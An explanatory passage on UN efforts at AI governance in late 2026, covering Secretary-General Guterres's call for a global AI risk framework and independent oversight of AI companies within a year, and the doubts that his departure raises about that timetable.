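In his last weeks in office, Guterres asked for much more than either body can deliver. On 23 November, at the end of the Barbados summit, he called on states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing the risks of AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted the framework within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

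The next day he told the Security Council what it should involve. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he repeated his July request for common baselines and common methods of evaluating risk. He also called for "credible and independent oversight" and said that companies that build AI systems must be held accountable, as companies already are in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. He again urged prompt negotiations on a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, which are outside the scope of the Compact and the Dialogue because both are limited to civilian AI.

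This is closer to Mohammed's position in the spring of 2024 than anything in the Compact is. But the call is his, and no comment by her on it has been found.

The timetable looks very optimistic. Governments needed eleven months after the Compact just to settle the terms of two bodies with no power over anyone, and independent oversight of AI companies would be far more contentious. Guterres also leaves at the end of December, so his successor will have to lead the effort for eleven of the twelve months. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) call the choice of that successor critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*. They are probably right, although they work for an AI policy advocacy group and might be expected to say so. The next Secretary-General could quietly drop the proposal, since no government has to act on it.

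When the Dialogue meets again, in New York in 2027, the Panel's members will still be in office, but Guterres and Mohammed will have left.
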